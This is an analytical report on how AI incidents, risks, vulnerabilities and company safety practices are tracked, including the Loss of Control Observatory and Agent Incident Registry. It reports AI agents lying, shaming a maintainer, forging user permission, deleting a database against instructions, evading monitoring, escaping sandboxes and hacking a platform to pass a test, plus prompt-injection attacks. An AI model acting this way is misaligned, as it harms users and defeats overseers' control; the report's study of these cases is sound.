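The OECD and MIT trackers depend on what journalists choose to cover. An AI agent that deletes a programmer's files and then lies about it will rarely make the news, but the programmer may well post a screenshot. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs the project with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

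In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe reducing more than three million posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 to 698 incidents.

| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting deception or shock, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 posts |
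| Screening | A cheap language model discards marketing, jokes and general discussion, and keeps borderline posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and images and gives a score out of 9; posts need at least 5 | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, and researchers check the 14 that went viral | 698 incidents |

The researchers looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, which may be only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

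A post scores 5 if it has clear evidence of such behavior and an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. With a threshold of 6, the researchers would have reported 182.

No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

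Most cases are less dramatic. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its user the place. Other agents have inserted fake user messages into a conversation to give themselves permission. The Observatory acknowledges that most of its cases caused no significant harm, so many would fail AIID's test for an incident.

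Some posts may be fakes, because screenshots are easy to alter. A link to a shared chat is more reliable, since it opens the company's own copy of the conversation, which the user can't alter. The researchers told the scoring model to give lower scores to likely hoaxes and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines, because a cluster of reports can justify an investigation even though no single report is fully reliable.

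#### How well the model agrees with people

The Observatory is the only one of the four trackers to publish a numerical test of its classifier against human judgment. Two experts scored 52 posts, and nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

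A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. "Quadratic" means that each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the best result of the nine models, and was highly consistent between runs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, although Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the model exceeded the agreement between humans. The consensus was usually the average of the experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks, so almost any competent scorer should agree with the average better than the two experts agree with each other. The researchers also chose Opus 4.6 because it did best on these 52 posts, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

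The rarity of genuine cases is a bigger concern. The 52 test posts included examples of every behavior of interest, but in the real data only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 500, then with 183,420 posts to score, more than 360 of the 895 would be false reports. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. A better check would be to have people review a random sample of the posts that passed and report how many they would have rejected.

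#### Start date and latest totals

Published accounts disagree about when the Observatory began. CLTR's report of 28 August 2026 gives its founding date as February 2026, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Eastern Eye and The News International write that monitoring began in November. The data in *Scheming in the wild* go back to 12 October 2025. February 2026 is the best date for the Observatory's founding, and the earlier data may come from older posts that researchers collected later.

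The same summary gives 158 cases for June 2026 and 306 for July. In the 30 days to 7 August the Observatory recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The running total reached 1,664 on 9 August. This total may include cases from late 2025, since the data start in October, although press reports present it as the figure for 2026 alone.

Most of the people who posted these cases were software developers using AI at work. The Observatory therefore has a lot of information about coding agents, and much less about AI in settings where users don't discuss their tools on X.

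### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) also concentrates on agents, but people make the decisions. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press, and had found 602 candidates by September 2026. Software suggested which candidates described the same event, and a curator reviewed every suggestion. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

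Every record needs a source that the team has retrieved and a sentence quoted from it word for word. The team set aside another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a supporting source. The public can submit sources under the same rule through the project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. A quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but the claim may still be false.

AIR's most useful feature is that it separates harm that occurred from weaknesses that someone only demonstrated. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything, which AIR marks as "realized" harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on it. AIR marks this case, which had no known victim, as "demonstrated".

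It also records how each event came to light:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The totals depend heavily on this mix. Kumar and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes cases such as driverless car crashes, and those in which a person acted on an AI's bad advice. Of these 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

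The 24% figure mostly reflects who publishes, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. One security research site, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, because only 14 of the 170 records removed involved harm. If a few prolific researchers stopped publishing for a year, the share would rise even if agents had not changed.

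Autonomy may well increase harm, but because of the same problem, these records can't show by how much. Realized harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, which mostly respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which almost never involve a victim, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems.

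#### Failures without an attacker

AIR works better as a check on what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might call. All the cases involve an attacker, and they cover three of the twelve kinds of system in AIR's classification.

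None of the 92 safety failures in AIR involved an attacker. Some agents ran destructive commands, while others published things that nobody had asked them to. InjecAgent is designed to test one type of attack, so an agent could get a perfect score on it and still delete its user's database, as an agent on Replit did. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would miss a type of failure that has already hurt people. To cover that gap, Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and ability to recover from mistakes, with no malicious text involved.

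A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a test omits something, so this comparison doesn't require AIR to be complete. Estimating how often agents fail would require much more, including a count of how often people use them.

One person assigned or settled the registry's initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking all 487 records, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The sources for 390 records don't establish whether a safeguard worked. The authors disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry covers.

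### Speed, breadth, duplicates and errors

The four trackers would record an incident like the Replit case at different speeds. The first reports of that case appeared on X, so if something similar happened today, the Observatory could collect the post within minutes. Its public totals take longer, and the figure for July came out on 28 August. The OECD's monitor would probably add an entry within four days of the first news coverage. The MIT tracker would add the incident in its next update after AIID's editors had processed it, and AIR would add it once a curator had found and checked a source.

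| | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Loss of Control Observatory | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | World news | AIID records | Posts on X | 17 kinds of public source |
| Who decides what qualifies | Language models | AIID's editors | Language models, with some human review | A human curator |
| Evidence on accuracy | No error rate in its published method | Spot checks: about 20% of severity ratings off by one or two points | Test on 52 posts | Second reviewer, but no agreement score |

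The OECD's monitor is by far the broadest. In July 2026, sample entries on the OECD's site included the case of a 14-year-old in Logroño, Spain, who had allegedly made sexual deepfakes of nine classmates, and a dispute about discriminatory layoffs. Neither would appear in AIR, which excludes deepfakes, or in the Observatory, since in both cases the AI apparently did what somebody wanted. But the monitor probably misses most of the minor incidents that developers post about, in which an AI acted against their wishes, because newspapers don't cover them.

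Duplicates are common enough to distort any of these counts. Merging removed 22% of the Observatory's qualifying posts and 19% of AIR's candidates, so both totals would have been about a quarter higher without it. Merging can also combine separate incidents by mistake. The Observatory's software may combine posts up to 60 days apart if they name the same product and the same kind of action in similar enough words, so two programmers who each lost files to Claude in the same month could be counted as one incident. AIR's merges are the easiest to check because the full list is public.

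Human curators and language models also make different mistakes. Curators' errors are mostly omissions, which are hard for outsiders to spot. A language model reads everything it receives but can repeat the same misjudgment thousands of times, and changing the model or prompt can abruptly shift a whole data series. The MIT project therefore relabels all its records whenever its method changes. The OECD's monitor shows the model's reasons beside each entry, so a sensible precaution is to read a sample of the entries behind any striking number.

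## How are risks recorded before they cause harm?

Risk lists cover what might go wrong, including harms that have never occurred, while incident trackers record only what has gone wrong or nearly did. Anyone following AI's progress needs both, because comparing them shows which predicted dangers have started to appear. Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways AI might become dangerous included some that begin inside the system itself, without anyone's plan or mistake. Ten years later, many of the Loss of Control Observatory's cases look like mild versions of that danger, which also shows how far events still are from the worst predictions.

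Some risks may never turn into incidents. For example, a race between companies to release AI too quickly has no obvious date or victim, so an editor would struggle to record it as an incident. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, found that over 75% of the documents they reviewed discuss socioeconomic or environmental harm. In the AI Incident Database, such harm is not among the four most common domains, according to machine-assigned labels. The most common is malicious use, with 283 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between forward-looking categories and records of real events as an open problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which publishes both kinds of data, tells AI assistants that use its data to keep reported incidents separate from predicted risks.

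### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues built the repository because people who write about AI risk often use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to government surveillance. The team looked for existing frameworks that classify AI risks in general, and left out those limited to one industry or one type of risk.

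The searches, which began in April 2024, returned 17,288 records. Two researchers checked titles and abstracts for relevance while machine-learning software kept moving the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The researchers stopped once several conditions were met, including 50 irrelevant records in a row, and left 9,343 records unread.

This shortcut nearly failed because the software placed one of four key papers the team already knew about several thousand places down the queue. The team switched to a different model, which ranked that paper in the first two. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then copied each risk word for word into a spreadsheet, with a page number.

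The repository now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Twice a year, the team reviews documents suggested by authors, other experts and the public. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risks. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents suggested up to March 2025 but only 9 of the next 78, which may mean that few general frameworks are left to find.

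The repository's 1,725 entries cover far fewer different dangers. If ten documents list privacy as a risk, the repository has at least ten entries for it, and a document's heading and subheadings each count as separate entries.

#### Two ways to classify a risk

For each of its two taxonomies, the team started with an existing one, tried it on the collected risks, and changed the categories until the risks fitted. The causal taxonomy grew out of Yampolskiy's list and asks three questions:

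| Question | Possible answers, with share of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI (42%), human (38%), other or unclear (21%) |
| Intent: is the outcome expected? | Intentional (35%), unintentional (35%), other or unclear (30%) |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment (13%), after deployment (62%), both or unclear (25%) |

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas but no good place for failures of the AI system itself. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

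| Domain | Subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Power centralization |
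| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals |

Suppose someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The entity is recorded as human, the intent as intentional and the timing as after deployment. The risk belongs to the malicious actors domain, under the subdomain "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". If a chatbot invents the same story by mistake, the entity changes to AI, the intent to unintentional and the subdomain to "false or misleading information". Both stories might deceive readers equally, but a developer would need different safeguards against each.

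Many risks could fit several subdomains, and coders chose the one that seemed most relevant. Usually only one person coded each risk. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

### How likely are the risks?

The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, and the number of documents that mention a risk mostly reflects what experts have chosen to write about. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Several of the documents are closely related taxonomies from Weidinger's group, so some ideas are counted more than once. Newer topics are undercounted. Risks from AI systems interacting with one another, for example, appear in only 7% of frameworks.

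*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no new AI-specific precautions, and again assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

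These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
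| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order within the table means very little because the severity scores are almost identical. The ranking also changed when all the experts named their three biggest concerns. Overreliance on AI, which was 20th by severity, came 8th.

The study shows that how often documents mention a risk is a poor guide to how much it worries experts. Even assuming precautions were taken, experts gave each of the 24 risks, including the multi-agent risks that few documents mention, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

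The percentages themselves are much less reliable. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They found their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard an estimate of 20% is consistent with one of 2%. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

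"Catastrophic" also covers very different outcomes. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths. The risks overlap too. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding up the percentages would exaggerate the overall danger.

The severity scale is based partly on Mylius's work on classifying incidents. This should make it easier to check the forecasts against actual harm in 2030, at least where that harm leaves a public record. Until then, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, a chart of the 24 risks by severity and likelihood, is best read as a summary of expert opinion.

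### Registers of technical weaknesses

A vulnerability register records specific weaknesses, such as a particular bias in a named model, whereas a risk list might include biased AI in general. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, collects reports of such weaknesses from contributors. Each entry has an identifier, a short description and labels for the type of problem and the stage of development.

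*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2025 AVID entry about a model that rates whether a text is positive or negative. The sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" is neutral, but the model's rating changes with the country. AVID's labels for the entry include "ethics", "group fairness" and "deployment".

The entry doesn't identify anyone harmed by the bias, so AIID would probably treat it as an issue. But it is easier to verify than most incidents, because anyone with access to the model can type in the sentence and look at the rating, without having to reconstruct a past event. The entry also links to the model's page, which lists the bias as a known problem.

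AVID is small and irregularly updated. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. CVE was several times larger even at its launch. AVID's counts depend on how many people contribute, so they can't show whether AI systems are becoming more secure.

MITRE, the nonprofit behind CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. Its entries describe attackers' aims and techniques in a standard format, modelled on MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer systems. Security teams can use ATLAS to decide what to defend against, while AVID is more useful for checking whether a particular model has a known fault.

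### Scorecards of AI companies

Scorecards assess whether companies are prepared for the risks on these lists. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

FLI's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and companies could add more through a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered, and FLI averaged their grades without publishing individual ones.

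The scores below use the American grade scale, on which an A is 4.0. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
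| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI dropped a letter grade by losing 0.03 points, which is too little to matter. Seven of the eight returning companies scored lower, but FLI had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so some of the decline could come from these changes. The gap between the top three and the rest is much larger and appears in both editions.

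Openness also raises a company's grade. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and xAI fell sharply in the first edition for which it didn't respond. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but FLI concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

A few indicators reflect FLI's own views. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could disagree with that policy and still test its models well. But this indicator is only one of ten in its domain, so it can't explain most of the low marks.

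Companies have mostly responded by defending their safety work in general terms. After the December edition, OpenAI said that it shares its safety frameworks and "rigorously" tests its models, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models advance. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automated message.

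FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence lack a plan for managing it safely, and that reviewers found this "kind of jarring". No company got more than a D for "existential safety" in that edition of the index, and the best grade in July was a D+. In 2024, Tegmark said the purpose of the first index was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. FLI addresses complaints about missing evidence through its survey, in which companies can disclose what they haven't published.

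Other trackers focus on companies' written commitments. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates published safety frameworks on how well they identify, measure, reduce and govern risks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org examine companies' efforts to prevent catastrophes, but when FLI published its July index, neither had been updated since September 2025. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so agreement between these projects is weaker confirmation than it looks.

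FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. It is firmer than the letter grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a written commitment, so it depends much less on the reviewers' judgment.

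Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer scorecard on 1 December that tests the models themselves. It measures how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, combining four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up when users try to get around them. A company can't raise its score by publishing a better policy, but the score doesn't show whether the company would delay a dangerous release.

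## Which incidents never reach a public database, and which are recorded wrongly?

Openness improves a company's rating on company scorecards but can make it look worse in incident databases. A company that publishes an account of its AI's failures adds to its own incident count, while one that keeps quiet may never appear. Databases also contain entries that shouldn't count, because some repeat an event that another entry already covers and others attribute an incident to AI without proof.

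### Six filters between an event and a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. Two of its co-authors, Sean McGregor and Simon Mylius, each started one of the trackers described above, so the criticism comes partly from inside the field.

| Filter | What has to happen | Events left (invented numbers) |
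|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that somebody could notice | 700 |
| Attribution | Somebody recognizes it as an AI failure | 490 |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 118 |

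The last column is illustrative. It starts with 1,000 harmful events and assumes that 70% of those reaching each filter get through, which leaves 1,000 × 0.7⁶, or about 118. Together, the six filters remove 88% of the events, though none is especially strict. Even if more editors allowed the database to pick up every published report, the total would rise only to 168, because most of the losses happen before an editor could see anything.

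When events must pass several filters, differences in their pass rates compound. Suppose 90% of one kind of event pass each of six filters, compared with 50% of another. A thousand events of each kind would produce 531 records of the first and 16 of the second. Anyone who took the database at face value would conclude that the first kind was more than 30 times as common.

Nobody knows what percentage of incidents are missing from public databases or recorded wrongly. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases two lists are missing from how much the lists overlap, since two independent lists that share few cases must both be missing many. This method would make the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor look more complete than they are. Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on largely the same sources, so an event missing from one is more likely to be missing from the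 other.

### What the databases tend to miss

When an American chatbot produces a shocking reply, the incident is very likely to end up in a database, because users share screenshots, the company issues a statement, and it is clear that AI was responsible.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees only a refusal and may blame their own finances. No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist reports on it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern. The second case could easily harm more people than the first. Some cases fall between these extremes, such as algorithmic discrimination that comes out through a lawsuit, where somebody has to pay for the evidence.

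Language can affect both whether an incident is recorded and how accurately. Some AIID contributors search for foreign stories with translation tools, but most submit incidents they happen to read about. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Errors can also be introduced when foreign stories already in a database are processed later. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the responses to incidents from articles in three databases. When they checked a sample of 100 articles, the errors were concentrated in those not written in English.

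Government secrecy and limits on press freedom can keep incidents from becoming public. Governments may suppress details of terrorism-related incidents on national security grounds. Where journalists can't safely report on the police, a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition may be recorded only in a police file. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to assume that a country or industry with no recorded incidents has had none.

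They also expect prominent companies to be overrepresented. Journalists are more likely to report a small mistake by a famous chatbot than the same mistake by an obscure supplier to a local government. A company can also have a high incident count simply because it sells many products.

Many victims have reasons to stay silent, or don't know they are victims. Someone who sent money to a scammer using a cloned voice may be embarrassed, or may still believe the caller was a relative. Criminals don't announce their methods, and failed attacks mostly go unreported. Private conversations are hard to observe, so a chatbot's bad advice to a suicidal user may become public only if the user dies and the family finds the messages.

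Some harms become less visible as they become more common. The first sexual deepfake scandal at a school may make national news, but the hundredth probably won't. Mengesha and colleagues consider such deepfakes common enough that population surveys would measure them better than incident reports do.

### What AI companies know about their own systems

AI companies hold far more records of misbehavior than any public tracker. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. In each, an advanced model had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed safeguards, hijacked websites, tried to avoid monitoring and escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments).

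Mills reports only that most of these incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, so it is unclear how many did. A few clearly had consequences outside the companies. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Hundreds of agents also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this case the most severe.

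The companies' tens of thousands and AIID's roughly 1,700 incident numbers measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the public sees only a few percent of AI incidents. The companies' total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to provoke bad behavior. AIID normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat every blocked attack as near harm.

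The volume of testing also inflates the total. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. At the same rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts, even if none succeeded. A published rate like Anthropic's is more useful than a total because readers can see how many opportunities the model had and how artificial the test was.

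Companies and databases may count events differently, even when both would include them. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The AI Incident Database covers the institute's findings in one record, Incident 1633, with four reports attached. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry about unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

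Event counts and record counts can differ by much more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes press coverage of OpenAI agents that accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times between April and June and got around a filter meant to block them. A security log might contain thousands of events from this case, but an AIID editor would probably create one record.

The Axios report is still good evidence that public databases miss many incidents because nobody with access to the information has disclosed it. Many of the episodes in the report had not become public, even though the companies or outside researchers had already detected them. The UN case reached the press only in late September, about three months after the activity took place.

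### One event, several entries

Public databases also count some events too many times. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged users in the United States to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They then examined what the matching entries contained:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: separate individual cases | 1 | 3 |
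| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The OECD's raw entries suggest a nearly tenfold increase. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, four cases remained across both years, far too few to show a trend. AIID yielded more individual cases with only a tenth as many entries overall. This shows that a bigger database may not contain more distinct events, but it doesn't prove that AIID is more complete, because the searches differed somewhat.

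This topic is probably one of the worst for duplication, because a death often leads to a lawsuit and the OECD's software tends to record the later coverage as a separate incident. The monitor as a whole probably has a much lower proportion of duplicates.

General stories also make it hard to count the people affected. AIID's 12 matches for 2025 included three safety tests and three broad entries that each covered many possible cases. One of the broad entries was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, and its total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two of the broad entries.

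Combining databases adds more duplicates. Popchanovska and colleagues pooled 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, for a total of 9,705, without removing events that appeared in more than one. If the OECD's monitor had covered every event in the other two, the pool would contain at most 7,027 different events, and fewer if the monitor itself contained duplicates.

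### When nobody has established that AI was involved

The LLM Production Incident Tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, listed *State v. Smith* as an AI incident even though the defense lawyer told the court that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the part of the brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The Nebraska Supreme Court decided the case, a criminal appeal, on 4 December 2026. The lawyer admitted not checking the citations properly and could not explain where they came from.

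Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) compared the entry with the court's opinion. The court struck the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations came from. The tracker accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. The entry broke Axis's own published rules, which exclude rulings that identify false citations without establishing their origin.

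As part of its screening, Axis requires a language model to find an exact quotation in the source. This guards against invented evidence, but a genuine quotation may still not support the label beside it. Newsroom America could not tell whether software or an editor had made the mistake, and had no response from Axis. The site's menu listed 47 incidents and the main table listed 48, so a correction may already have been under way.

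The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that no AI was used. In another Nebraska case from the same year, the court found 22 problematic authorities in a brief by Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that Lake said no when a justice asked whether he had used AI, then admitted days later that he had. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reported that the court's opinion had called the brief "potentially AI-generated".

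A tracker that requires proof of AI use will miss lawyers like Lake unless they admit to it. But if it attributes every fictitious citation to AI, it can't show how often such citations have another cause. It would be better to mark AI involvement as disputed and count those cases separately. One legal tracker's entry for Lake's case, *Prososki v. Regan*, partly does this by giving both Lake's denial and the other side's claim that AI had produced the citations.

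AIID's rules are closer to the strict approach. Editors must check that a source says AI generated the material. A suspicion or a flag from an unreliable detection tool isn't enough. *State v. Smith* would probably fail that test unless new evidence emerged, whereas Lake's case would pass because of the admission.

Automated summaries can make weak claims look stronger. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 375 statements that their model had extracted from news articles and found that 86.7% were faithful to the source. Most of the others left out either a qualification such as "allegedly" or the name of the person making the claim. A researcher who analyzed only the extracted statements would mistake some accusations for facts.

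### An archive or a census?

Atherton and McGregor respond to complaints about coverage by describing AIID as a "selective, evolving public record rather than a complete census of AI ...". They ask researchers not to use incident counts to compare safety unless they have a defensible measure of exposure (how often the harm could have occurred) and a clear account of coverage bias.

This is a reasonable defense of a database meant to help people avoid known failures, because an engineer can learn from one well-documented crash without knowing how many others went unrecorded. But it doesn't justify false or duplicate entries, since a selective database can still describe its incidents accurately and list each one once.

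Popchanovska and colleagues heed the warning by reporting results separately for each database, which limits the effect of overlap between them, and by describing their findings as patterns in media coverage. They also acknowledge that companies may fix problems without disclosing them.

Mengesha and colleagues are also careful about raw counts, but they treat database records as a "hard lower bound" on harm, reasoning that the true amount can't be less than what is already on record. That holds only if AI was involved in every recorded event and no event was counted twice. They argue that underreporting outweighs the overcounting. That seems right to me for most harms, but it is less certain for rare, shocking events that journalists cover repeatedly, where duplicates could outnumber the missing cases.

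Mengesha and colleagues found that monitoring of AI harm still relies on raw incident counts, without standard definitions or any adjustment for how widely people use the systems. AIID's website makes such counts easy to use, because its company pages show how many incidents each company has been involved in. The warning that these numbers don't measure blame or relative safety appears near the end of a long guide written mainly for editors.

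## How do outside groups track what AI models can do?

Capability trackers are easier to check than incident databases, because anyone with access to an AI model can repeat a test, but not an incident. However, developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so outsiders have to estimate the details, and models improve so fast that a hard test can become useless within a year.

### Epoch AI's model database

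Epoch AI's database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, and its *AI scaling* page put the total above 3,700 by late November. According to the *Inclusion* page, the database includes a model only if reliable documents describe it, it learns from data, and somebody has trained it. SNARC, an early machine that learned through a network of artificial neurons, meets these conditions, but a historically important theoretical work on similar machines does not because nobody trained a model for it.

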